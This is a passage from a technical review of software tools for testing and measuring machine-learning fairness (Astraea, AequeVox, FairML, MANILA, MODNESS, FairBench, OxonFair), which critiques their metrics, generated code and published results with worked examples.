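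Some violations may have little to do with bias. In the sentiment tests, the violation rate was 18 per cent for neutral statements, for which the results list no sensitive attribute, and 9 to 11 per cent for tests of gender and race. Some of these systems may change their answer when almost any word changes. A tester could check this by swapping words that carry no social meaning and comparing the failure rates.

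The missing-word task also shows that a test can build in a view of fairness. When a sentence described a doctor travelling to a hometown, the language model BERT gave "his" a probability of 70 per cent and "her" 18 per cent. For a nurse, the figures were almost reversed. Soremekun and colleagues, who put the share of women among American doctors at 44 per cent, leave users to decide whether the ideal is an equal split or the actual share of women in each job. But Astraea's test compares the doctor with the nurse, and a model passes only if the probabilities are similar. A model that reproduced the employment figures exactly would probably fail, because women make up a much larger share of nurses than of doctors.

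For group fairness, Astraea instead calculates the average probability of "his" and "her" for each of 43 occupations and flags those far from the median. About one in ten was an outlier. This definition flags only some of the differences that the usual one would flag, according to Soremekun and colleagues' own proof, although they call it stricter. A model that wrote "his" for nearly every occupation could pass, because no occupation would stand out.

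### Writing a grammar for a new domain

In the survey, Astraea has a tick for letting users state their own bias models. How far this goes is easiest to see with an example. Suppose the bank uses language software to decide which complaints are urgent, and its complaints manager worries that the software takes older customers less seriously. The manager could write:

```text
Complaint → Customer "reports that the bank" Problem
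Customer  → "A young customer" | "An elderly customer"
Problem   → "lost a cheque" | "charged a fee twice"
```

With Customer as the sensitive attribute, each test compares two complaints that differ only in the customer's age. The manager would add another problem or age group by adding an alternative to a line. Soremekun and colleagues suggest adding words such as "young" and "old" to test for age bias, and non-binary pronouns to test for gender bias beyond men and women. When they tested singular "they", the three pronoun-linking systems gave no output for more than 90 per cent of the sentences.

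A grammar like this contains much of a bias model. It defines the attribute and the groups without being tied to a dataset. But it doesn't specify which group is at risk or which outcome is favourable, so Astraea would report a violation whether the software rated the older customer's complaint as less urgent or more urgent. The user also can't express a new measure in the grammar, since it describes only the inputs and not how to score the outputs.

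Soremekun and colleagues report that a first grammar took 30 to 45 minutes to write, or about an hour with checking. Adapting it to another task took less than half an hour. Those times are for researchers who knew the method and could borrow sentence patterns and word lists from existing datasets. The manager would take longer and would probably need a programmer to connect Astraea to the complaints software and specify how to compare two urgency ratings.

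The generated sentences can also sound odd. In a survey of 205 people, they scored 6.3 out of 10 for making sense, compared with 7.8 for sentences written by people. A system might fail on a sentence that no customer would send.

### AequeVox: speech in worsening conditions

Speech recognition may work equally well for everyone in a quiet room but fail some speakers sooner as noise increases. *AequeVox* (2021) describes a tool that simulates such conditions. The user supplies recordings sorted by group, such as native and non-native speakers of English. AequeVox applies eight kinds of distortion, including added noise, and makes each one stronger step by step.

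At each step, AequeVox compares the recogniser's transcript of the distorted recording with its transcript of the original, so nobody has to transcribe what the speaker actually said. In a hypothetical example, mild noise changes 2% of the words for both groups, while strong noise changes 6% for native speakers and 20% for non-native speakers. Recognition has degraded faster for the non-native speakers, and AequeVox reports a violation if the difference between the groups exceeds a threshold.

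AequeVox tests robustness, so it can miss inaccuracy. If a speech recogniser mistranscribed half of what a group said in the original recordings and made the same mistakes in the noisy ones, the transcripts would match and the test would not detect the errors.

The evaluation covered commercial speech recognisers from Google, Microsoft and IBM. On average, non-native speakers had 109 per cent more errors than native speakers, women had 528.5 per cent more than men, and speakers of Nigerian English had 156.9 per cent more than speakers from the English Midlands. Women therefore had more than six times as many errors as men, but a ratio can be that large when the other group has very few errors. Human listeners rated most of the distorted recordings as easy to understand, so the distortions did not make failure inevitable.

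These results come from few speakers and from versions of the recognisers that are now about five years old. They may also reflect differences between the recordings. If one group's recordings have worse microphones or harder sentences, the recogniser may seem biased against those speakers when the equipment or the text is causing the errors. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) warns that studies of fairness in speech recognition reach their conclusions in inconsistent ways and that bias in a dataset can mislead them. It recommends analysing as many variables as the data contain. AequeVox partly protects against differences between recordings by comparing each one with a distorted copy of itself, but a poor recording may still deteriorate faster than a good one.

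### Automated testing with different room for the user

| | Themis | Astraea | AequeVox |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Decision software | Language software | Speech recognition |
| The user supplies | An input schema | A grammar | Recordings sorted by group |
| The tool changes | Fields in a record | Words in a sentence | Sound quality |
| Sign of unfairness | Decisions change or group rates differ | Outputs differ between related sentences | One group's transcripts worsen faster |
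| The user can redefine | Attributes, threshold, population | Sentences, attributes, groups | Groups, distortions, threshold |

All three tools create tests, run them and compare the results without hand-written measurement code, so they automate more of the work than AIF360 or Fairlearn.

The tools differ more in expressiveness. Astraea's users can describe a new kind of bias in a notation short enough for a non-programmer to read with some patience. Themis accepts any attribute in the schema but offers only its two scores. AequeVox works only for speech. Its users can supply recordings of any group, but the definition of unfairness as faster degradation is built in. None of the three has a notation for a new fairness measure.

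### Testing large language models

The systems that Astraea tested gave short, fixed kinds of answer, such as a sentiment label or a missing word. Large language models write free text, and people use them for a much wider range of tasks. *GenFair* (2025) describes a method for testing these models, and argues that Astraea's grammars fail to reflect real language and that tools based on handwritten templates miss subtle biases.

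*GenFair* replaces fixed grammars with three techniques from ordinary software testing. Equivalence partitioning divides possible inputs into classes that the system should handle alike and takes examples from each. Boundary value analysis chooses values at the edges of those classes, such as ages just below and just above retirement. Mutation makes small changes to existing sentences to add variety. The aim is to cover combinations of attributes, such as being an older immigrant woman, that testing one attribute at a time would miss.

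More varied tests should find more faults, but the user may give up some control. The complaints manager can read every word in a grammar that will represent an older customer, whereas someone has to check automatically generated sentences afterwards to make sure they still test for the original concern.

Free text also makes it harder to decide what counts as a violation. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between its answers to a man and a woman could be chance. Testers need to repeat each question and check whether the answers differ more between the groups than within them. They also need a way to measure how much two answers differ. Advising a woman to ask for a lower salary matters more than changing the greeting, but a comparison of the wording alone might rate the two differences equally. The distance function that Galhotra and colleagues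 proposed for hotel listings would be useful here, with a domain expert deciding which differences matter.

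## FairML, MANILA and MODNESS: tools that generate assessment code

The testing tools described so far let users create new inputs but not new fairness measures. MODNESS has a notation for defining both a bias and a fairness measure, and it generates a Python program that runs the assessment. FairML and MANILA also generate the assessment program, but their users choose from existing metrics. All three tools take their standard metrics from AIF360.

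FairML, MANILA and MODNESS use model-driven engineering. The user fills in a structured document, called a model (unrelated to machine-learning models), and a generator writes the program from it. A metamodel defines what the document may contain. The generator inserts the user's entries into gaps in code templates, so entering a tolerance of 0.2 produces a line of code that sets the tolerance to 0.2. Users don't need to program, but they can only ask for what the metamodel allows.

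### FairML: a questionnaire and a text file

A FairML user describes an assessment in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. The file lists a dataset and metrics, and can also list classifiers to train and mitigation algorithms to try. The tool's documentation, *FairML* (York and Maastricht Data Science Group), recommends starting with a command-line wizard that asks questions, offers a default answer to most of them, and uses the answers to choose metrics and mitigation algorithms. FairML then writes the YAML file, a Python program and a notebook for running the program step by step.

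The questions form a decision tree, so a user who has never heard of equalized odds can find a suitable metric. A user who knows the metrics can edit the YAML file directly. In the documentation's example, the user adds the Theil index by typing `theil_index` at the end of the file and running the generator again.

This works because AIF360 already has a Theil index. The bank in the earlier example couldn't add the cost of wrongly refused loans this way, because no function of that name exists. A programmer could add the function to the generated Python, but running the generator again would probably overwrite the addition.

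The York and Maastricht group checked the generated programs by comparing their results with those of AIF360's own example programs, and accepted any difference up to 0.1. That tolerance is loose for fairness metrics, because a program that reported the invented university's gap in admission rates as −0.06 instead of −0.15 would pass.

### MANILA: a form that rules out broken experiments

MANILA uses a feature model, which lists the options in a family of related products and the combinations that don't work. A car maker's feature model might rule out a tow bar on the car with the smallest engine. In MANILA, the products are fairness experiments, and the options include learning algorithms, mitigation methods and metrics. *Modeling Quality and Machine Learning Pipelines through Extended Feature Models* (2022) describes an early design where a machine-learning expert builds the feature model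 and MANILA generates the configurations that meet the stated requirements.

d'Aloisio (2025), in *MANILA*, describes a later web version for people who know machine learning but not fairness. The feature model has become a form with seven sections, where the user names the columns of the dataset and ticks the methods and metrics to compare. If a choice would make the program crash, the form disables it and displays the reason. For example, reweighing doesn't work with one type of neural network, so a user who has ticked that network can't tick reweighing. The user can run the experiment on MANILA's server or download the program, which would suit a bank that can't upload its customers' records.

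These constraints ensure that the experiment runs, but it may still measure the wrong thing. For example, it might compare acceptance rates when the real problem is wrongful refusals. To help users choose what to measure, MANILA includes a set of questions adapted from FairML's.

The program tries every combination of learning algorithm and mitigation method, as Fairkit-learn's search does. It can present the Pareto-optimal results, or combine the chosen metrics into one score and pick the best model. d'Aloisio and colleagues list the mean, harmonic mean, minimum and maximum among the functions for combining metrics.

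The choice of function can change which model ranks first. The table uses the four models from the Fairkit-learn example and subtracts each gap in acceptance rates from 1, so that higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Accuracy | 1 − gap | Mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.835 | 0.828 | 0.76 |
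| D | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.72 |

Both means select model B. The minimum selects A because accuracy is the lower of the two scores for every model, so the gap never affects the choice. Someone who chose the minimum hoping to protect the worst-served group would instead get the model with the largest gap.

MANILA counts as supporting metric composition in the survey of 27 tools because of these functions. They are useful for ranking models by a combination of existing metrics, but they don't let users take a metric apart or build a new definition of fairness.

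To test MANILA, d'Aloisio repeated three published experiments on a mitigation algorithm he had helped develop. The original experiments took almost 200 lines of code, while MANILA requires users to write none. The old and new results did not differ significantly in any of 18 statistical comparisons, though the lowest p-value was 0.08. This is weaker evidence of agreement than showing that the results match within a stated margin.

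### MODNESS: stating the bias before choosing a dataset

MODNESS keeps the description of a bias apart from the data. A user writes the bias model first and connects it to a dataset later. The bank's complaints manager, who could name the two age groups in Astraea's grammar, can also state in MODNESS which group is at risk and which outcome is favourable:

```text
GroupBias "complaints" {
  definition: {
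    domain: "banking";
    source: HUMAN_DISCRIMINATION;
    sensitiveVariables: {
      SensitiveVariable { name: "age"; values: "younger", "elderly"; }
    };
    positiveOutcome: "marked urgent";
    unprivilegedGroup: {
      SensitiveGroup { name: "elderly customers";
                       sensitiveValue: "age.elderly"; }
    };
    privilegedGroup: {
      SensitiveGroup { name: "younger customers";
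                       sensitiveValue: "age.younger"; }
    };
  };
}
```

The manager could read this and, with an example to copy, probably write it. A group can also combine attributes, such as elderly women.

The user has to name at least one source of the bias from a fixed list, such as human discrimination or wrong sampling. This requirement is questionable because the manager doesn't yet know whether the software is biased, let alone why. The source doesn't appear in the generated programs that d'Aloisio and colleagues print, so a wrong guess wouldn't affect the calculation, but it could mislead a coworker who reads the file.

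### Connecting the bias model to the data

The second part of the document is the analysis. It contains a sentence stating the aim, a mapping from each entry in the bias model to the dataset, and one or more metrics. d'Aloisio and colleagues give these mappings for their two main examples:

| Entry in the bias model | University admissions | Library recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | Gender: column `sex` | Popularity: column `frequency`, the number of projects that use the library |
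| Favourable outcome | Admission: 1 in column `admitted` | Recommendation: top fifth of column `ranking` |
| Unprivileged group | Women: 0 in `sex` | Unpopular libraries: bottom four fifths of `frequency` |
| Privileged group | Men: 1 in `sex` | Popular libraries: top fifth of `frequency` |

With this division, a bank that buys a competitor can keep its own bias model and add a second mapping for the competitor's records. A legal expert who has approved the bias model doesn't have to review it again, although somebody still has to check the new mapping.

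The mapping is also where a non-programmer is most likely to need help. The complaints manager knows what "elderly" means in the bank's policy but may not know how the database stores a customer's age.

### Building a metric from counts and sums

For a standard metric, the user gives its name, the value that represents perfect fairness and a tolerance.

For a custom metric, the user builds a formula from functions. MODNESS offers arithmetic operations, logarithms, sums, expected values, probabilities and group sizes. A group size is the number of records that meet a condition, and conditions can refer to the groups and outcomes already defined. The measure for the library recommender is a ratio of two group sizes. In outline, it looks like this:

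```text
Ratio
  left:  size of (unpopular libraries AND recommended)
  right: size of (recommended)
```

This metric takes about 25 lines in the real notation. The generator turns those into one line of Python, like the AIF360 version shown earlier, so the notation saves a programmer no time. Its advantage is that every choice is labelled, so other people can find it.

For example, MODNESS has most of what the bank's refusal-cost metric seems to need, because a dataset can declare extra columns and the functions include sums and group sizes. However, none of the published examples adds up a column of costs. The lending expert would see the divisor on the right-hand side of the ratio, whereas it was easy to overlook in the Python version.

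The program MODNESS generates reads the dataset, turns any column with a cutoff into zeros and ones, calculates the metric and prints "Fair" or "Biased". It uses a class that extends AIF360's ClassificationMetric with MODNESS's own functions. MODNESS is effectively a form-based front end to AIF360's older interface.

### The software-library case

d'Aloisio and colleagues chose library recommendations to demonstrate that MODNESS can handle a new domain. The problem comes from Nguyen, Rubei and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems for Third-party Libraries*, a study that two of MODNESS's developers worked on. Nguyen and colleagues took 5,200 Java projects, showed a recommender called CrossRec half of the libraries that each project used, and checked whether it suggested the other half. CrossRec recommended a connector for MySQL databases to 1,065 projects,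 but only 97 had it among their hidden libraries. Ten rare libraries appeared among the hidden ones 37 times altogether, and CrossRec recommended just one of the ten, to one project.

This looks like a real bias, and it can hurt developers as well as the authors of obscure libraries. The MODNESS model defines the top fifth of libraries by use as popular and measures what it calls coverage:

Coverage = unpopular libraries recommended / all libraries recommended

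A coverage of 1 is supposed to mean that the recommender has no popularity bias. MODNESS reports a coverage of 0.29 and the verdict "Biased".

The target of 1 is wrong. Four fifths of the libraries are unpopular by definition, so a recommender that ignored popularity and chose at random would have a coverage of about 0.8. Suppose there are 1,000 libraries, of which 200 are popular, and the system recommends the 200 with the highest ranking. Since every library either is or isn't recommended, we can also calculate the statistical parity difference:

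| Recommender | Popular libraries recommended (of 200) | Unpopular libraries recommended (of 800) | Coverage | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage as in the MODNESS result | 142 | 58 | 0.29 | −0.64 |
| Blind to popularity | 40 | 160 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Meets the target | 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A recommender that met the target would never suggest a popular library. Its statistical parity difference would be 0.25, outside the tolerance of 0.2 that d'Aloisio and colleagues use for the university, and the bias would now be against popular libraries.

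The table also suggests that this case didn't need a custom metric. With both cutoffs at a fifth and one row per library, coverage and statistical parity carry the same information:

Statistical parity difference = 1.25 × coverage − 1

AIF360 includes statistical parity, which has a sensible target of zero and would have shown the bias just as clearly. The coverage ratio might still be easier to explain to a software developer.

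### A program that can't print "Fair"

The generated program has a second problem, in the lines that produce the verdict. With the numbers filled in, they amount to this:

```python
if abs(coverage) < 1.0 + 0.2:
    print("Biased")
else:
    print("Fair")
```

Coverage can't exceed 1, so it is always below 1.2 and the program always prints "Biased". Even a recommender that met the target exactly would fail. The table of results also gives the target for this case as 1.2, so the mistake isn't confined to the sample program.

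For the university, the generated test is the other way round. It prints "Biased" when the size of the gap is greater than 0 + 0.2, which is correct for a metric whose best value is zero. Both models give the target with the same operator, EQUAL, so neither contains an entry saying whether high values are good or bad. Measuring the distance from the target would work for both:

```python
if abs(coverage - 1.0) > 0.2:
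    print("Biased")
```

With this test, 0.29 still counts as biased, so the published verdict is right for this recommender. A recommender that ignored popularity would score at the cutoff, so whether it counted as biased would depend on chance.

As printed in the 2024 preprint, both sample programs would stop with an error before producing a verdict because they use the variable `ground_truth_label_name` without defining it. The full programs in MODNESS's repository may define it.

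### Coverage and relevance

The library model's stated aim is to recommend relevant libraries regardless of their popularity, but its coverage formula does not measure relevance. A recommender could score well by suggesting obscure libraries that nobody needs, and Nguyen and colleagues found something close to this when they tested four recommenders. Only LibSeek recommended many rare libraries, and on the dataset that all four ran on, about 3 per cent of its suggestions were correct, compared with 34 per cent of CrossRec's.

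Equal opportunity would fit the stated aim better. It would compare how often the system recommends unpopular and popular libraries, counting only those the project needs. Nguyen and colleagues had the data for this, because they knew which libraries they had hidden. They also used a novelty measure that gives credit for rare libraries only when the project uses them.

Nguyen and colleagues use "coverage" for a different metric, the number of distinct libraries that the system recommends to anyone divided by the number of libraries that exist. The ratio in MODNESS is closer to another figure they report, the percentage of each project's recommendations that come from the less popular four fifths of libraries. d'Aloisio and colleagues support their 0.29 by comparing it with an average coverage of 0.35 from the original study. If that 0.35 uses Nguyen and colleagues' definition, the two numbers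 measure different things and their closeness is a coincidence.

The cutoff for popularity is also questionable. One of Nguyen and colleagues' datasets has 13,497 libraries, so about 2,700 count as popular, but only 3,285 appear in more than one project. Some popular libraries near the cutoff are probably used by only two or three projects, so a developer might well not consider them popular.

### The Arduino case and a target in the wrong direction

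The other new domain is recommending components for Arduino projects, small electronic devices that hobbyists build and program. d'Aloisio and colleagues assess the recommender twice, once by how many people viewed an item and once by how many gave it a "respect", similar to a like. The metric is generalized cross-entropy, with a target of at least 0.8. The scores are 0.31 for views and 0.28 for respects, so MODNESS classifies both as biased.

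Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues (2019), in *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy*, proposed the metric as a measure of unfairness. The user first states what share of the benefit each group ought to get. The metric then measures how far the actual shares depart from the fair ones. With the setting that Deldjoo and colleagues use, and ignoring the sign, the formula is:

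Unfairness = ½ (Σ p² / f − 1)

Here p is a group's actual share, f is its fair share and the sum runs over the groups. The result is zero if every group gets its fair share, and it grows as actual shares move further from fair ones. On a job site that Deldjoo and colleagues analysed, regular members received 88 per cent of the recommendations and paying members 12 per cent. The score was 0.29 when an equal split counted as fair, and 0.68 when the fair split gave paying members two thirds.

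A target of 0.8 or more therefore favors unfair recommenders. One that gave every group exactly its fair share would score 0, and MODNESS would label it biased. With two groups and an equal split as the ideal, this version of the formula can't exceed 0.5, so no recommender could pass. With other ideals a score of 0.8 is possible, but only for a very unequal recommender. If the target were 0 and the tolerance 0.2, both Arduino results would still count as biased, so the verdicts may again be right despite the faulty test.

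Deldjoo and colleagues designed the metric so that a domain expert could state the fair shares, since equality isn't always the aim. This is a simple way to express domain-specific fairness without a new formula. d'Aloisio and colleagues don't report the fair shares they used for the Arduino items, so the scores can't be interpreted.

### The head-to-head comparison

d'Aloisio and colleagues compared MODNESS with FairML and the 2023 version of MANILA, which *Democratizing Quality-Based Machine Learning Development through Extended Feature Models* introduced. They gave each tool a point for each of three features under expressiveness and three under automation:

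| Feature | FairML | MANILA | MODNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract bias definition | No | No | Yes |
| Custom metric | No | No | Yes |
| Metric composition | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Expressiveness** | **0** | **1** | **3** |
| Publicly available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generates code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guides the user | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Automation** | **3** | **3** | **2** |

The expressiveness scores match what the tools' notations offer, but they don't show some differences. FairML scores zero because its YAML file has no place to define a new metric, but a programmer can still add one to the generated code. MANILA and MODNESS each get a point for metric composition, although MANILA's functions rank models while those in MODNESS build new measures.

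Public availability is an odd feature to list under automation, because it doesn't affect how much work a tool saves. The list also omits a large part of what FairML and MANILA automate. Both can train models and apply mitigation methods, which MODNESS can't do. A bank that only wants to assess the fairness of an existing model needs neither capability, but for a bank still choosing a model, they matter more than any of the three features scored.

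The same people built MODNESS, chose the features and awarded the points, and one of them, d'Aloisio, also led the work on MANILA. An outside team might have given FairML credit for its range of mitigation algorithms or asked whether a newcomer could finish an assessment with each tool.

d'Aloisio and colleagues also ran the tools on the same cases:

| Case | Metric | FairML | MANILA | MODNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
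| COMPAS | Equalized odds | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| German credit | Equal opportunity | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| German credit after mitigation | Equal opportunity | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| University | Statistical parity | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Libraries | Coverage | Not run | Not run | 0.29 |
| Arduino, views | Cross-entropy | Not run | Not run | 0.31 |
| Arduino, respects | Cross-entropy | Not run | Not run | 0.28 |

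The values are close, as expected, because all three tools take these metrics from AIF360. d'Aloisio and colleagues attribute the small differences to different train-test splits. Giving each tool the same file of predictions would have been a better test, because any difference in the results would then reveal a fault.

They conclude that the three tools reach the same outcome in all four shared cases, but for German credit this depends on rounding. The program that MODNESS generates for the university labels a result biased only if its magnitude exceeds the tolerance of 0.2. By this rule, −0.23 and −0.25 are biased, but FairML's −0.20 is fair if it is exact and biased if the unrounded figure is −0.201. A one-word output doesn't show how close the result was to the tolerance.

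The two recommender domains ran only in MODNESS, which shows that FairML and MANILA have no coverage or cross-entropy metric. The domain itself is less of an obstacle than d'Aloisio and colleagues suggest when they present this result as proof that the other tools can't express fairness in new domains. If someone first converted popularity and recommendation into yes-or-no columns, either tool should be able to calculate statistical parity for the libraries.

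### Checking whether a metric makes sense

MODNESS's developers set a coverage target that a neutral recommender would miss and a cross-entropy target in the wrong direction, and the tool accepted both. They know the notation better than anyone, so other users will probably make similar mistakes. A formal language can catch spelling errors and references to things that don't exist, but it can't check whether a definition matches what the user meant.

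The COMPAS example in the preprint has a similar mapping error. The bias model names non-white men as the unprivileged group and white women as the privileged group. The mapping connects "non-white men" to the codes for female and male, with no code for race, and "white women" to the codes for male and white. The published result may come from a corrected file, but someone who read only the group names would not notice the error.

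A tool could catch some of these errors. Before running a custom metric on real data, it could calculate the metric for random predictions and for predictions that favour each group as much as possible. It could then warn the user if random predictions counted as biased or if no predictions could count as fair. In the library case, this test would have produced both warnings within seconds.

### Later versions and the missing user tests

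d'Aloisio and colleagues haven't tested their claim that domain and legal experts can write a bias definition without a data scientist. The MANILA paper also only plans a user study, in which students, researchers and practitioners would do one experiment in Python and one with MANILA. The evaluations that FairML's documentation describes cover running time, correctness and lines of code, with no users.

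Installing MODNESS is itself an obstacle. According to the instructions reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *modness*, the user must install Java and Eclipse (a program for software developers), add two extensions, import several projects and start a second copy of Eclipse from inside the first. The steps for generating code start from a model made in a separate Eclipse editor and don't cover files written in the text notation. A complaints manager could perhaps write the bias model in an email and have a programmer do the rest.

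MODNESS's repository lists version 1.0.0, dated April 2024. By 2025, two people had written all of the code, and nobody had starred or forked the repository. The developers plan to add a web interface and suggestions for sensitive attributes and metrics, and to test MODNESS with users from companies and universities. The suggestions would supply the guidance that MODNESS lacked in the head-to-head comparison.

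MANILA's web form makes it easier for ordinary users, but the 2025 version still has no abstract bias definitions or custom metrics. Its developer lists MODNESS as related work but doesn't combine the two. A joint tool could let a domain expert define the bias and the measure, and then search for a model that does well on both fairness and accuracy. Other researchers are also writing languages for fairness. For example, Morales, Clarisó and Cabot at the SOM Research Lab have a notation for describing bias tests for large language models.

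## FairBench, OxonFair and the AR metamodel: fairness measures built from parts

MODNESS users write a new fairness measure as a formula of counts and sums. FairBench, a Python library, instead gives users larger parts that fit together, so they choose a combination rather than write a formula. OxonFair, another Python library, lets users combine a goal with a limit and then adjusts a model to meet them. The AR metamodel is a mathematical scheme for describing who receives what and when that is fair.

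### FairBench's four parts

Researchers usually design a fairness measure as a single piece, so a measure for comparing two groups of loan applicants may not work for three groups or for a recommender. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, break existing measures into four parts that users can recombine:

- the pairs of groups to compare (C)
- a base measure to calculate for each group, such as the acceptance rate (F)
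- a way of comparing two groups' values, such as subtraction (⊘)
- a reduction, which turns all the comparisons into one number, such as the maximum (⊙)

The general formula is:

Bias = ⊙ [ F(Sᵢ) ⊘ F(Sⱼ) ], over all pairs of groups (Sᵢ, Sⱼ) in C

Zero usually means the groups fare equally. Rebuilding statistical parity for the invented university starts with the admission rate as the base measure and subtraction as the comparison. Comparing men with women gives 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and comparing women with men gives −0.15. The maximum is 0.15, which is the absolute value of the statistical parity difference.

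Changing one or two parts produces other measures that researchers had proposed separately:

| Measure | Groups compared | Base measure | Comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | A group and everyone else | Acceptance rate | Difference | Maximum |
| Disparate impact | A group and everyone else | Acceptance rate | 1 − ratio | Maximum |
| False positive rate gap | A group and everyone else | False positive rate | Difference | Maximum |
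| Differential bias | Every pair of subgroups | Acceptance rate | 1 − ratio | Maximum |
| Subgroup parity | Each subgroup and the whole population | Acceptance rate | Absolute difference | Weighted mean |

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos define equal opportunity correctly in their text, but their table mistakenly lists its base measure as the acceptance rate, leaving out the condition that the person deserved the favourable outcome.

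Individual fairness also fits the formula if each person counts as a group of one. The comparison divides the difference between two people's outcomes by a measure of how different the people are, which someone still has to define, and the reduction takes the largest result.

Some measures need more than one number per group. A ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold for acceptance changes. Two groups' curves can have the same area beneath them and still cross, which means the model works better for one group at strict thresholds and for the other at lenient ones. FairBench therefore keeps the curves as well as the areas, and can measure the area between the curves.

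### A new measure for three age groups

Suppose the bank from the earlier example wants to compare the cost of wrongly refused loans across three age groups. It has the same 300 borrowers and 40 wrongful refusals, and the average cost of a refusal across all ages is $425.

| Age | Borrowers | Wrongful refusals | Average cost of a refusal | Gap from overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 90 | 12 | $400 | $25 |
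| 30 to 60 | 180 | 24 | $375 | $50 |
| Over 60 | 30 | 4 | $800 | $375 |

The base measure is the average cost, each group is compared with the whole population, and the comparison is the absolute difference. With the maximum as the reduction, the bias is $375. With a mean weighted by group size, it is:

0.3 × 25 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 375 = $75

The maximum highlights borrowers over 60, while the weighted mean nearly hides them because they are a tenth of the total. But the figure for this group comes from four people, so one unusual loan could account for much of the $375. The bank has to decide whether it cares more about the worst-treated group or the typical borrower, and should check the group sizes either way.

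The maximum also depends on which pairs the bank compares. If it compares every age group with every other, the maximum rises to $425, the gap between the oldest borrowers and the middle group. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest weighting each pair by 1 minus the difference between the two groups' shares of the population. This gives a weighted mean of $275, but the weights are hard to justify here. Two groups that each contain 1 per cent of the borrowers would get a weight of 1 because they are the same size, while a pair containing most of the bank's customers could get much less.

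The printed formula for the weighted mean also omits the division by the total weight. Because the formula counts each comparison in both directions, following it literally would give $150 instead of $75 in the comparison with the whole population.

A tolerance can be another part of the measure. If the bank ignores gaps of up to $50 in each group, only the $325 for the over-60s remains, and the weighted mean falls to $32.50. If it subtracts $50 from the final weighted mean instead, the result is $25. A written policy that tolerates "a difference of $50" would have to specify which calculation to use.

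### The FairBench library today

PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, lists FairBench version 0.9.1. According to its project page, FairBench has more than 300 measures that a programmer can call by name, and each name describes the parts that make up the measure. For example, `pairwise_maxdiff_tpr` compares the true positive rates of every pair of groups and takes the largest difference.

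A programmer can also request a report that covers many combinations at once. FairBench's *Reports* describes one report that compares groups in pairs and another that compares each group with the whole population. A third keeps every comparison without reducing them to one number, in preparation for a draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283. Users can restrict a report to the parts they want:

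```python
groups = fb.Dimensions(fb.categories @ age_group)
report = fb.reports.vsall(
    predictions=accepted, labels=repaid, sensitive=groups,
    measures=[fb.measures.tpr],
    reductions=[fb.reduction.maxdiff])
```

The parts are less interchangeable in the library than in the formula, because the library combines the comparison and the reduction into one option, such as "maximum difference". The "weighted mean" option includes no comparison. In a documentation example with two men and three women, the weighted mean of accuracy is 0.6, which is the model's accuracy across all five people. A programmer who replaced "maximum difference" with "weighted mean" would get an average performance and might mistake it for an average gap.

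Measuring the refusal cost would also take some programming, because the documented inputs (predictions, scores, true labels or targets, and groups) don't include what an error costs each person. The 2024 paper says reports accept base measures defined outside the library, so a programmer could write a measure of refusal cost.

FairBench's *Full reports* recommends computing many measures first, then asking the people affected which of the apparent problems matter. In the workflow d'Aloisio and colleagues describe, experts instead define the bias before anyone measures it. Computing everything first can reveal a problem that nobody suspected. But the report in the tutorial has more than a hundred numbers, and some would probably look bad by chance even for a fair model. A company could also keep the measures on which its model does well and drop the rest, so it would help to record which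 measures were considered and why.

The tutorial combines gender and race into ten groups, one of which contains a single person. It warns that results for such a small group are noise and suggests setting a minimum group size. It also describes "fairness stamps", a selection of well-known measures with warnings about their use. Most of the steps can be done in a browser interface, which can also export the Python code for an assessment, so someone who doesn't program could run one of the standard reports. Adding a new base measure still requires a programmer.

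Like FairBench, the mlr3fairness package for the statistical language R builds measures from parts. According to its *Fairness Measures*, it combines a base measure with an operation such as subtraction or division.

### OxonFair: a threshold for each group

Most mitigation algorithms enforce only a few standard definitions of fairness. OxonFair, built at the University of Oxford, has one mitigation method that works for many more. The method starts with a model that gives each person a score, then chooses a separate threshold for each group. The bank might accept men with a score of at least 0.7 and women with a score of at least 0.6.

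Each choice of thresholds produces four counts per group: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Delaney and colleagues designed OxonFair to handle any group measure calculated from these counts. These include the standard measures and less common ones, such as the lowest true positive rate of any group.

The user states an objective, a constraint and a limit:

```python
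predictor = FairPredictor(loan_model, validation_data, groups)
predictor.fit(accuracy, recall.min, 0.9)
```

Recall is another name for the true positive rate. This code searches for the most accurate thresholds that accept at least 90 per cent of the borrowers in each group who would repay. A lending expert could state such a rule in a sentence, and it translates almost word for word into code. If no thresholds meet the minimum, OxonFair returns the ones that come closest, so the programmer has to check the result.

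The four counts can't express the refusal cost because they weight all wrongful refusals equally, as Aequitas Flow's audit does. The bank could instead limit the rate of wrongful refusals in each group.

### The search and its cost

OxonFair finds the thresholds by trying combinations. To avoid recounting everybody each time, it sorts the people in each group by score and keeps running totals. Suppose a group has five borrowers:

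| Score | Repaid? | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | No | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | No | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each row gives the counts if the bank accepts everyone with that score or higher. The true positives are the borrowers so far who repaid, and the false positives are those so far who didn't. Subtracting these from the group's totals gives the other two columns. (The description in Delaney and colleagues' paper swaps false positives and false negatives.)

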